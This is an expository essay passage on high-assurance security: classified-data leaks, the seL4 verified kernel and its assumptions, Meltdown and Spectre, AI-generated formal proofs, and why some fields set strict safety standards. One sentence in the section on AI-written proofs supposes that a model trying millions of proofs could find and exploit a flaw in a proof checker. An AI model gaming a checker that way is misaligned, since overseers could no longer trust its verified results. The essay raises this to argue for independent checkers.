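The best-known leaks from US classified networks did not pass through a guard. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents from a secret network, many of which she had copied onto a rewritable CD. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a systems administrator's access, took a large collection of top secret files from the NSA, reportedly on portable drives. A CD holds about 700 megabytes, which a covert channel running at one bit per second would take nearly 180 years to leak.

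Defenders of guards can reply that the devices were never meant to stop an authorized user. NIST's catalogue defines flow control as regulating where information can travel, in contrast to who may access it. Manning and Snowden had legitimate access to their networks, and neither needed a connection to another network to carry files out of the building. Their leaks are not evidence about the quality of any filter, just as John Walker's espionage was not evidence that the Navy's ciphers were weak.

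The reply is a sound defence of the guard, but a network's owners want to stop secrets from leaving by any route. A guard can help indirectly, because once staff have an approved way to move files, the owners can disable the CD burners and USB ports. Many owners still allow some transfers on removable media. The Pentagon's 2015 policy, written after both leaks, lets local officials authorize designated staff to make them.

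Other measures target insiders directly. NIST's catalogue includes giving users only the access their work requires, separating the people who run a system from those who audit it, and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. The Department of Defense (2016) made some controls mandatory for its special access programmes, which have tighter restrictions than ordinary classified work. Local officials could previously adapt these controls, but senior leaders were "no longer willing to accept the risk of high volume data loss". The department still allowed one senior official in each component to waive the controls in extreme situations.

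## Operating-system kernels proved correct: seL4 and its predecessors

A cross-domain guard is mostly software running on an operating system. An attacker who controls that operating system can copy files without passing them through the guard's filters. Login screens and encryption programs have the same weakness because they too depend on the kernel, the code that runs in the processor's privileged mode.

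Ordinary programs must get memory and processor time from the kernel, and the processor blocks their access to anything the kernel has not granted. Nothing restricts the kernel itself in this way. If one faulty line of kernel code lets a program write to the kernel's memory, that program can change the records of who may access what, and every safeguard on the machine fails at once.

Most kernels are too large to prove correct. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, many of them in drivers for hardware such as disks and network cards, and a flaw in any driver the machine loads can compromise everything else. A *microkernel* keeps only the code that needs privileged mode, about 10,000 lines, and runs drivers and file systems as ordinary programs. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of one microkernel, seL4,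 does what its specification requires.

### Attempts before seL4

US officials wanted verified kernels long before anyone could prove one correct. Class A1, the highest rating in the US government's 1985 computer security criteria, required developers to specify a system's design mathematically and prove that it obeyed a model of the security policy. Developers only had to argue informally that the code matched the design, so a programming error could go undetected in the evaluation.

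Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, spent most of the 1980s building a kernel to this standard for its VAX computers. The kernel let one machine run several operating systems at different classifications, each as if it had the computer to itself. Digital cancelled the product in 1990. It had found too few buyers, and had taken so long to deliver the product that customers could get newer machines with more features but weaker security. Low sales are especially damaging to high-assurance products because assurance costs almost the same however many copies are sold. If proofs and evaluation add a hypothetical $20 million, the extra cost per customer is $2,000 with 10,000 customers and $200,000 with 100.

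The government tried again with separation kernels, which divide one computer into compartments and allow only approved communication between them. In 2007 it published a *protection profile* for them, a standard set of requirements under the Common Criteria, and a Green Hills Software kernel passed the evaluation in 2008. Officials withdrew the profile in 2011, explaining that a conforming kernel did not by itself give enough confidence that the larger system would protect national security information.

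Klein, Andronick and colleagues likewise warn in *seL4*, their account of the proof, that proving the kernel correct does not make it secure for every purpose, because security depends on the whole system, including the people in it.

### From specification to machine code

Klein and colleagues show what testing can miss with a tiny program that divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Testing it with 4 and 2, then with 8 and 16, runs every line without error. But with −1 and 0, the program divides by zero and crashes. Any good tester would think of that case, but a kernel has too many cases for testers to think of them all, whereas a proof covers every possible input.

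The seL4 proof uses *refinement*, which means showing that a detailed description of a system never does anything that a simpler description rules out. There are four levels:

- The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does, but not how.
- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. Programmers first wrote this version in Haskell, a language whose programs are relatively easy to reason about.
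- The C code is a hand translation of the Haskell version, optimised for speed.
- The binary is the machine code that a compiler produces from the C.

A toy kernel might have a single operation, which chooses the next program to run. Its abstract specification lets the kernel choose any program that is ready, and requires it to idle if none is. If programs A and C are ready while B waits for data from the network, the kernel may choose A or C, but not B.

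The executable specification keeps a queue and always takes the first program in it. If the queue is C, A, the kernel chooses C. To show that such choices are always correct, the proof needs an *invariant*, a condition that holds before and after every operation. Here, the queue must contain exactly the programs that are ready. The first program in the queue is therefore ready, so the abstract specification permits the choice. If the queue is empty, no program is ready and the kernel correctly idles. The argument works for any number of programs in any order.

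The C code stores the queue as an array and a count. At this level, the proof must show that the code checks the count before reading the first entry. Without that check, the kernel might read an old entry from an empty queue and run a program that is still waiting.

A real kernel has many operations, and each must preserve the invariant. If the programmer forgot to remove C from the queue when C stops to wait for a message, the next choice may be wrong even though the code that makes it is correct. The seL4 team proved about 80 invariants for the executable specification. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first refinement, from the abstract to the executable level.

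The general rule has the same structure. Let *R*(*σ*, *s*) mean that the abstract state *σ* matches the detailed state *s*. In the toy example, *σ* is the set of ready programs, *s* is the queue, and they match if they contain the same programs. The team had to prove the following for every possible step:

If *R*(*σ*, *s*) holds and the detailed system can move from *s* to *s*′, then the abstract system can move from *σ* to some *σ*′ for which *R*(*σ*′, *s*′) holds.

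Each step of the detailed system therefore corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract one, and the two stay matched however long the kernel runs. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

The proof holds even if the programs running on the kernel misbehave. Klein and colleagues modelled a user program as something that can change any memory it has access to, in any way. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones, and it rules out whole classes of attack. For example, nobody can take over the verified code with a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than a program has reserved space for and overwrites adjacent memory.

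Functional correctness, as the team calls this property, does not guarantee that the kernel keeps secrets. If the toy kernel chose A whenever a secret bit was 1 and C whenever it was 0, both choices would satisfy the abstract specification, but a program could learn the secret by noticing when it ran. Researchers therefore also proved *integrity*, which means that a program cannot change data without authorization, and *confidentiality*, which means that it cannot learn other programs' data without authorization.

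The confidentiality proof restricts the scheduler much more. Until 2026, developers who relied on it had to set each compartment's share of processor time permanently when they built the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, verified a version that can switch between schedules, so a system can use longer time slices while it starts up and shorter ones afterwards.

### What the proof cost

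The specifications, the Haskell prototype and the C code together took about 30 person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would take eight person-years, including six for the proof. That is twice what a standard formula for estimating effort predicts for a kernel of this size built conventionally, without special assurance.

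The team also considered proof cheaper than conventional methods that provide less assurance. It later put the cost of seL4 at under $400 per line of code, compared with about $1,000 for traditionally developed high-assurance software. The team made this comparison itself, using a very small kernel it had designed to be easy to verify.

The original proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. By 2022 it had grown to more than a million lines as researchers extended it to more properties and processors, according to Andronick's *The seL4 Verification Journey* (2022).

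Much of the proof's value came from the bugs it exposed. When the team checked the C code against the executable specification, it found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use and automated analysis. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. An A1 evaluation would have relied on informal argument to show that the code matched the specification.

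Whenever programmers change the kernel, someone has to repair the proof. One simple new operation took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke important invariants, and the team needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations* documentation page, verification still takes longer than software development, so the proofs cover only some versions of the kernel.

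### Which versions the proofs cover

"seL4" therefore refers to a family of kernels with different levels of assurance. The table combines the project's list with the results Proofcraft announced in June and August 2026.

| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, three other versions | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
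| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Announced, but not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes, since June 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

RISC-V is an open processor design, and x86 is the family found in most desktop computers and servers. The mixed-criticality version of seL4 lets vital tasks, such as a car's braking, share a processor with less important ones. The proof for this version took years because its developers had made wide-ranging changes to the kernel.

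The sources for the entry on RISC-V binary code conflict. RISC-V International's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* links to an earlier announcement that the proof extended to the binary, but the project's current list shows a proof extending to the binary only for the Sabre Lite version. A buyer who needs this assurance should ask which release the proof covers.

None of the proofs in the table applies to a kernel running on several processor cores, although most modern chips have more than one. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a setup where each core runs its own copy of the kernel. Multicore proofs are possible, at least for simple kernels. A 2026 proof of xv6, a small teaching kernel, covers eight cores running at once.

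### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that could still fail. They include about 340 lines of assembly code, which programmers write directly as processor instructions, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The proofs also assume that this assembly code manages the processor's caches properly. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

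The proofs assume that the hardware works as modelled, with no tampering and no bit flips from cosmic rays. Many devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume either that there are no such devices or that they do not do this. Chips often have circuits that limit which memory a device can reach, but no verified version of seL4 takes them into account.

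The original team also had to trust the compiler. For versions with a binary proof, automatic tools now check that the machine code matches the C code, so a compiler bug cannot go unnoticed in those versions.

The project's record suggests that the remaining danger lies in these assumptions. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, despite continuous testing and more than a decade of use. It has found defects in versions without proofs, including the multicore one, and small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out of verified versions. The project is reporting on its own product, but a similar pattern appeared when outside researchers tested CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. They used six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code and found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every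 other compiler they tested.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects that seL4 and CompCert had bugs despite their proofs and extensive peer review. This is compatible with the seL4 project's record if the seL4 bugs were in the unverified parts. Such bugs can still crash a computer or leak a secret, but engineers looking for them have to search about 1,500 lines of assembly and start-up code instead of 10,000.

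### The HACMS trials

The US withdrew its profile for separation kernels because it doubted that a good kernel would make the larger system secure. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, addressed that question in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The programme's engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

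The engineers put seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and operates the camera. They left much of the old software unverified, including the camera's, and ran it on Linux inside a sealed compartment that they assumed attackers could break into.

DARPA then gave professional hackers, known as a red team, control of the camera's compartment and had them try to attack the rest of the aircraft from there. They could crash the software in that compartment, but they could not break out of it or interfere with the helicopter's flight. The engineers later repeated the attack during a flight, and the helicopter kept flying normally.

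A failed attack is limited evidence on its own, because another team might have thought of a different one. The proof covers attacks on the kernel that nobody thought of. The trial tested things the kernel's proof leaves out, such as whether the engineers had divided up the system sensibly and given each compartment only the access it needed. Together, the proof and the trial make a much stronger case than either does alone, though neither covers an enemy who jams the radio or shoots down the helicopter.

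### Attacks through timing

In January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that let a program read secrets without exploiting a bug in any software. Both work because a processor saves time by carrying out instructions before determining whether they are needed or allowed. If they are not, the processor discards the results, but the instructions may leave traces in its cache.

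In Meltdown, the attacker prepares a table with 256 slots, one for each possible value of a byte, and makes sure that none of them is in the cache. The attacking program then tries to read a forbidden byte from the kernel's memory and look up the slot with that number. Suppose the byte is 77. The processor fetches slot 77 before it has finished checking whether the program may read the byte. When the check fails, the processor cancels both steps, but slot 77 stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each slot, finds that slot 77 is much faster than the others, and moves on to the next byte.

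Spectre makes the victim's own code read a secret that the attacker isn't allowed to read. The attacker trains the processor to mispredict which instructions the victim will need next, so it speculatively runs code that reads the secret. This again leaves a trace of the secret in the cache.

Neither attack revealed an error in seL4's proofs. The attacks read data without changing it, so they did not affect functional correctness or integrity. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's x86 processors, for which the seL4 project lists no confidentiality proof. On other processors, the confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its hardware model, and the project knew that the model left some out. The project says the proof covers all the places inside the kernel where a program might store data for another to find, but not timing.

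Still, the attacks showed how much that exclusion mattered. Someone who had read only that seL4 "provably" keeps secrets would have badly underestimated the risk on many chips. The developers added defences against both attacks on x86 in seL4 9.0.0.

Researchers who included members of the seL4 team proposed a more general remedy in 2019, called *time protection*. An operating system already prevents programs from sharing memory without permission. Under time protection it also prevents them from affecting each other's speed:

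- The kernel divides large shared caches, so that each compartment has its own part.
- When it switches compartments, it clears the smaller caches and other hidden records that the processor keeps to speed up its work.
- It makes every switch take the same time. If clearing a cache takes between 5 and 9 microseconds, depending on what the last program did, the kernel always waits until 10 have passed.

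The last step is necessary because the time taken to clear the cache could itself carry a message. It also uses processor time. A kernel that switches 1,000 times a second and spends 10 microseconds on each switch uses 1% of the processor's time.

Digital's engineers had faced a similar problem with the VAX kernel in the 1980s. They made the clocks that programs could read slightly and randomly inaccurate, which slowed timing channels without closing them. Time protection aims to close them, but the kernel can clear only what the processor lets it clear, and the researchers found that common chips had hidden records that software could not fully reset. To meet a strict standard for secrecy, engineers would need chip makers to provide and document a reliable way to clear these records.

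### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to verifying more software has been the labour of writing proofs. AI systems are well suited to this task because their failed attempts do no harm. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model produces nonsense, because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again.

In early 2026 models still struggled with seL4's proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a test in which two reasoning models attempted a typical theorem about the kernel's access records. Both recognised that it came from seL4, but neither could correctly use the standard proof command for such theorems. A system designed for seL4 did better, proving about 54% of the theorems in one evaluation (Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale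 Verification*, 2026).

Progress was rapid after that. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company.

The project began with fuzz tests, programs that feed random data to a library and watch for crashes. Many libraries already have such tests, and each implies a claim that no input will crash the library. The researchers automatically turned the tests into formal statements for Claude to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs establish that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

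No amount of fuzzing could establish this, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from the Russian technology news site OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

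OpenNET reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, while Keles puts the total at a billion. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. No one could read that much, but no one needs to, because a proof checker verifies every step.

Two other projects that autumn used AI to prove properties of a whole program and of a widely used protocol. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers an entire Linux program on an ordinary x86 processor, including the standard library code built into it. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service, including that an attacker who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages.

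All three projects worked on machine code instead of source code. This removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, and the same method works for programs in any language. But each proof applies to one binary on one kind of processor. Anthropic's proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, so they do not directly cover the same library compiled for an x86 laptop.

Proving that a program never crashes is easier than proving that it does exactly what a full specification requires, so these results do not mean that AI could now verify a new seL4 from scratch with a small fraction of the original effort. But the seL4 team spent most of its 20 person-years on proofs and the tools for writing them, and AI has greatly reduced the labor this work takes.

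### Choosing what to prove

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem is the one users need. seL4's abstract specification, for example, lets the scheduler run any program that is ready or leave the processor idle, so a kernel that never ran anything would satisfy that part. The executable specification fixes an order of priority, so people who need their programs to run on time have to know that the guarantee comes from this specification, not the abstract one.

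The no-crash property leaves out much more. A library that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong contents every time without crashing. Claude proved the stronger property that one such program, the Linux kernel's version of zlib, follows the published description of the format. That was possible because a precise description already existed. The fuzz tests also already existed. Most software has no description that precise, and the behaviour of an AI model is harder still to specify.

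When an AI writes the code and the proofs, a gap in the specification can easily go unnoticed. Vaughan (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote about 78,000 lines of security software along with its proofs. The human supervisor wrote neither, and only directed the agents and compared the specifications with published standards. The checker accepted all 49,280 of the small theorems the code had to satisfy, but three defects remained. In one, an agent had fixed the encoding in an encryption method at two bits per number, which was right for only some versions of the method, and none of the theorems ruled this out.

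*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells this kind of expertise, but Vaughan's example supports them. They also distinguish between using AI-written proofs to find bugs and using them to show that none remain. When the head of Anthropic's coding product asked Claude to formalise some of the company's own software, it produced 16 sets of fixes for real bugs, which were useful whether or not the specification was complete. Showing that no bugs remain requires a specification that describes everything the program should and should not do.

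People can still review specifications, since they are much shorter than proofs. DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal. These proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that readers have to trust, which is still about five times as long as seL4's abstract specification, which other researchers have studied and built on since 2009. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications for Signal, while other agents worked on the proofs without supervision.

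Easily produced proofs may weaken that kind of scrutiny. Keles points out that readers used to assume a verified system had worthwhile properties, because nobody would spend years and risk a reputation proving something trivial. AI has removed most of the work and has produced far more verified software than specialists can examine. Keles wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they proved and what they trusted. Proof checkers also need more scrutiny, because a model that tries millions of proofs might find and exploit a flaw that no human user would have come across. Developers can guard against this by running a second, independent checker, which Klein and colleagues thought would take only a few hundred lines of code.

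## Which features justify the stricter standard, and which make it attainable

A field can have strong reasons to demand a near-worst-case guarantee but no way to get one. A guarantee can also be attainable when most systems don't need it. Researchers proved the seL4 kernel correct, for example, although most computers work well enough without a proved kernel. The reasons for strictness and the means of achieving it therefore belong in separate lists.

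### Two lists and five cases

Four features justify a stricter standard than ordinary security's rule of spending in proportion to expected loss:

- One failure is catastrophic and nobody can undo it. A shop can learn from each theft, but no country can afford to learn from accidental nuclear explosions.
- Failure may go unnoticed. Someone whose key a spy has copied goes on using it, and the damage grows.
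- The attacker is a state, or needs to succeed only once. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 works well against shoplifters, but will almost certainly fail against an opponent who can try 500 times.
- The loss falls on people whom nobody can compensate. Owners who count only their own losses will spend too little on protecting them.

Six other features make the standard attainable:

- The system has a small function that engineers can write down.
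- It has a safe state, so engineers need not predict every accident.
- Engineers understand the mechanism down to its physics or its code, so they do not need millions of trials.
- The design changes slowly, so old evidence stays valid.
- Only vetted people use the system, which narrows the range of likely attackers.
- One authority pays for the system and can refuse to deploy it if the evidence falls short.

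In the table, "warheads" refers only to accidents, and "command" to the two-person rule and coded locks.

| Feature | Warheads | Command | Keys | Guards | Verified kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Justifies strictness* | | | | | |
| Catastrophic, irreversible failure | Yes | Yes | Possibly, in a war | Sometimes | Depends on use |
| Failure may go unnoticed | No | A launch no, a leaked code yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
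| State attacker, or one success is enough | No attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on use |
| Victims beyond compensation | Yes | Yes | Some | Some | Depends on use |
| *Makes it attainable* | | | | | |
| Small, written-down function | Yes | Locks yes, people no | Ciphers yes, handling no | Only for rigid formats | Yes |
| Safe state | Yes, a dud | Locked, but then useless for a genuine order | New key, but old traffic stays exposed | Yes, block the file | Not always, since halting can do harm |
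| Mechanism understood | Yes | Locks yes, people no | One-time pad yes, other ciphers partly | Diodes yes, filters partly | Code yes, processor partly |
| Slow change | Yes | Until recently | Mostly | No | Partly, since changes reopen the proof |
| Vetted users | Yes, but hardly needed | Yes | Yes | On one side only | Not needed |
| One authority pays and can refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, with local exceptions | No |

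No case has every feature. Accidental warhead detonation is the only one of the five with an official limit on the probability of disaster, even though it involves no attacker and could not go unnoticed. The scale of the harm was enough to justify a limit, and the mechanism's simple physics let engineers design to it. Guards have more of the features that justify strictness but fewer of those that make it attainable, so their owners have to accept some remaining risk.

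How strict a kernel's guarantees need to be depends on what runs on it. A kernel failure could bring down a helicopter or only interrupt a video game. No single authority decides who may use the seL4 kernel, but its correctness proof didn't require one, because the proof holds whoever runs the software. An authority matters more for adoption. Digital's secure VAX kernel failed because too few customers would pay for it.

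In several of the table's entries, engineers could give strong guarantees for locks, ciphers and data diodes, but had to rely on procedures and testing for the crews, clerks and document filters around them. The protection a guarantee gives therefore depends on how much of the danger has to pass through the guaranteed component. In a warhead accident nearly all of it does, because stray energy has to get through the barrier or the strong link. In espionage much of it may not, because a spy can photograph documents without attacking the cipher.

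### High stakes without strict practice

High-containment biology laboratories have nearly all the features that justify strictness. An escaped virus copies itself, an infected worker may spread it before feeling ill, and the victims may live on another continent. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes US oversight as a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance, with no overarching biosafety law. Each institution chooses the containment level for its own projects, from 1 to 4. Federal law requires background checks only for people with access to listed pathogens and toxins, and federal policies generally do not cover privately funded research.

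Reviewers assess these risks project by project. *High Risk Research* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, repeats an earlier recommendation that a single federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories. The government had not acted on it by December 2025. The combined risk matters here for the same reason Walske had to consider the whole arsenal. In 2022 the federal register listed 187 organisations with level 3 laboratories. If each had, say, one chance in 10,000 per year of releasing a dangerous pathogen, the national risk would be almost 2% a year, but someone reviewing a single project would not see that total.

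These laboratories lack most of the features that make strictness attainable. Staff can destroy a sample, but there is no safe state once a pathogen escapes. Nobody can fully specify in advance what an altered virus will do. No single authority controls the field, since, according to CIDRAP's *Federal report*, 19 countries and Taiwan have level 4 laboratories.

The US government can at least refuse to fund high-risk pathogen research. A new White House policy in 2026 bars federal money for seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. An independent board takes over reviews from the funding agencies, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government would need a new law to control privately funded work.

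The ban is strict, but its boundaries are unclear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight, said it could turn out too lax or too severe. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that other supporters of regulation also worry about the vague wording. About half of the 40 projects officials paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If an authority cannot describe the dangerous function precisely, its ban will probably cover some harmless work and miss some dangerous work.

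When a power grid fails, everyone notices and engineers can usually restore the supply, although a long outage can kill people. But a grid has no convenient safe state, because switching it off causes the harm its operators want to prevent. Many companies own parts of it, and they cannot stop it for a redesign.

*Nuclear Command and Control* observes that energy companies generally do not invest in cybersecurity unless regulators tell them to. A company can apply the expected-loss rule correctly and still not invest. Suppose an outage would cost the company $20 million and its customers $1 billion, and that a $1 million safeguard would lower the chance of an outage by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $10 million to the customers but only $200,000 to the company, so the company does not buy it.

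### How aviation reached one in a billion

Aircraft designers work to a target of at most one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. A jetliner has no small function that can be described on a page, and it cannot stop in mid-air, so aviation seems to contradict the list of features that make strictness attainable.

The target did not come from a cost-benefit calculation. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces it to British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

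10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA does not let manufacturers rely on this number alone. It rejects a design if experience shows that the failure can happen, even if the calculated probability is low enough. No single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. Manufacturers who multiply the failure rates of separate systems must also check for shared causes, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a repeated maintenance error.

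Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that nobody could establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours in advance, because a test would have to run for more than 114,000 years without a failure. Engineers instead test redundant parts and multiply the results, much as Sandia does for warheads. But no test reproduces real flight perfectly, and small discrepancies matter when the required failure rate is this low. Yet accident rates imply that critical aircraft systems do run for more than a billion hours between failures, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

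Downer argues that regulators in practice judge a new jetliner by the record of its predecessors. Manufacturers change designs slowly and build thousands of nearly identical aircraft, and investigators study every crash. After two Comet airliners were lost in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that metal cracked at the corners of square windows, a flaw that pressure tests had missed. Manufacturers put electronic flight controls in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

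Concorde departed from that tradition. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash in 2000. Downer calculates that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. A rate based on one crash is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about one crash in 9,000 flights to one in two million. That uncertainty supports Downer's larger point, because Concorde never flew enough to show whether it met the target officials devised for it.

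Operating experience with nuclear reactors is similarly limited. About 400 reactors of many different designs were operating in 2011. Downer estimates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their total operating time would be about a tenth of what regulators would need to confirm the reliability they require.

Aviation therefore relies on slow change and a very long record, including many crashes, instead of simplicity. Those crashes killed passengers, but the damage from each was limited and the industry could still learn from it. Warhead designers cannot collect evidence this way, so they need a mechanism simple enough to understand before it fails.

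### An enormous loss, a duty or a wealthy buyer

Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can produce very strict standards when the possible loss is large enough. Cutting a risk from 1% to 0.1% on a $10 million loss is worth

$10 million × (0.01 − 0.001) = $90,000

Cutting a risk from one in 100,000 to one in a million on a $10 trillion loss is worth

$10 trillion × (0.00001 − 0.000001) = $90 million

The second reduction is worth a thousand times more, even though the initial risk was a thousand times smaller. An owner who reasons this way would still stop at some point, because the next tenfold reduction is worth $9 million and the one after that $900,000. Much of what governments do fits this reasoning. *Nuclear Command and Control* calls it a rational decision to protect nuclear weapons and material "almost regardless of the cost". The Pentagon declined to set a comparably strict limit on plutonium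 dispersal, where the harm was smaller and the design penalty large.

However, the calculation requires a price for a destroyed city, and nobody has agreed on one. If one official values the loss at $1 trillion and another at $100 trillion, the same cut in risk is worth $9 million to one and $900 million to the other. They will disagree about a $50 million safeguard even if they accept the same engineering report. If someone puts no upper limit on the loss, any reduction in risk, however small, justifies any expense.

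Very low probabilities cause a separate problem. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only if its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has one chance in 1,000 of happening if it is. The probability becomes

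10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues consider a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw rather optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that the top journals get.

On these numbers, for a $10 trillion loss, a better safeguard that lowers the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion is worth about $10,000 to the owner, while an independent check that halves the chance of a flawed argument is worth about $5 million. Once the calculated risk is very low, cost-benefit reasoning itself favors spending on assurance over more safeguards. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) includes a physicist's estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider is below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such figures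 deserve little weight in this reasoning because no one can be that confident of an argument.

Officials still have to decide with the estimates they have. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to cite either. One obvious objection is that anyone could then block almost anything by alleging a tiny chance of a vast disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this objection does not matter when the alleged probability is far from tiny. That reply is reasonable but does not help with warheads, where the dispute is over a probability of one in a million.

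Some people see strictness as a duty instead. People near a bomber base never agreed to the risk of a nuclear accident, and on this view nobody may put their lives at greater risk to make a bomb lighter. Official language often sounds like this. Donnell quotes a presidential order that calls for the "most precise and stringent" safety possible. The aviation rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe also resembles a duty, because it applies however improbable the fault is.

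A weaker duty fits the evidence better than an absolute one. An absolute duty would forbid keeping nuclear weapons at all, since every weapon carries some risk, and the same order allows for operational requirements. Under the weaker duty, senior officials weigh costs when they set a limit, then forbid designers to reopen the question. This makes practical sense because an engineer with a deadline and a weight target is badly placed to judge how much risk strangers should bear.

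Strict standards seem to depend more on someone having the power to refuse unsafe work than on having a rich customer. The space shuttle's software was unusually reliable, and Leveson considers whether this was because it had one dedicated customer, a limited task and a budget that put quality ahead of cost. But the US government was also the only customer for new tax software, an FBI computer system and several air traffic control upgrades, and those projects failed expensively. Leveson thinks the difference was that NASA kept firm control of the work, while other agencies left it to contractors. Aviation supports this view, because there are many airlines and they are often short of money, but a regulator can stop an unsafe design from flying.

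The Pentagon held new warheads to the limit but kept many older ones in service for two decades. Of the three explanations, the priorities of the institution that paid explain this best. Either an enormous expected loss or a duty to the public should have led the Pentagon to retrofit or withdraw the older warheads quickly. The size of the loss explains why officials wanted a strict standard, but they enforced it only where someone had both the power and the will to refuse a weapon.

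### Where the guarantees failed

Most known failures in the five fields happened outside the conditions that the guarantees covered. The Soviet printing plant broke the rule that made the one-time pad secure. John Walker, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden had legitimate access. Minuteman crews already held the code that was supposed to restrain them, and the crews at Minot skipped the checks. Meltdown and Spectre used a channel that seL4's proofs left out. *Nuclear Command and Control* concludes that nuclear systems suffer from the same design bugs, blunders and careless operation as any others, despite the money spent on them.

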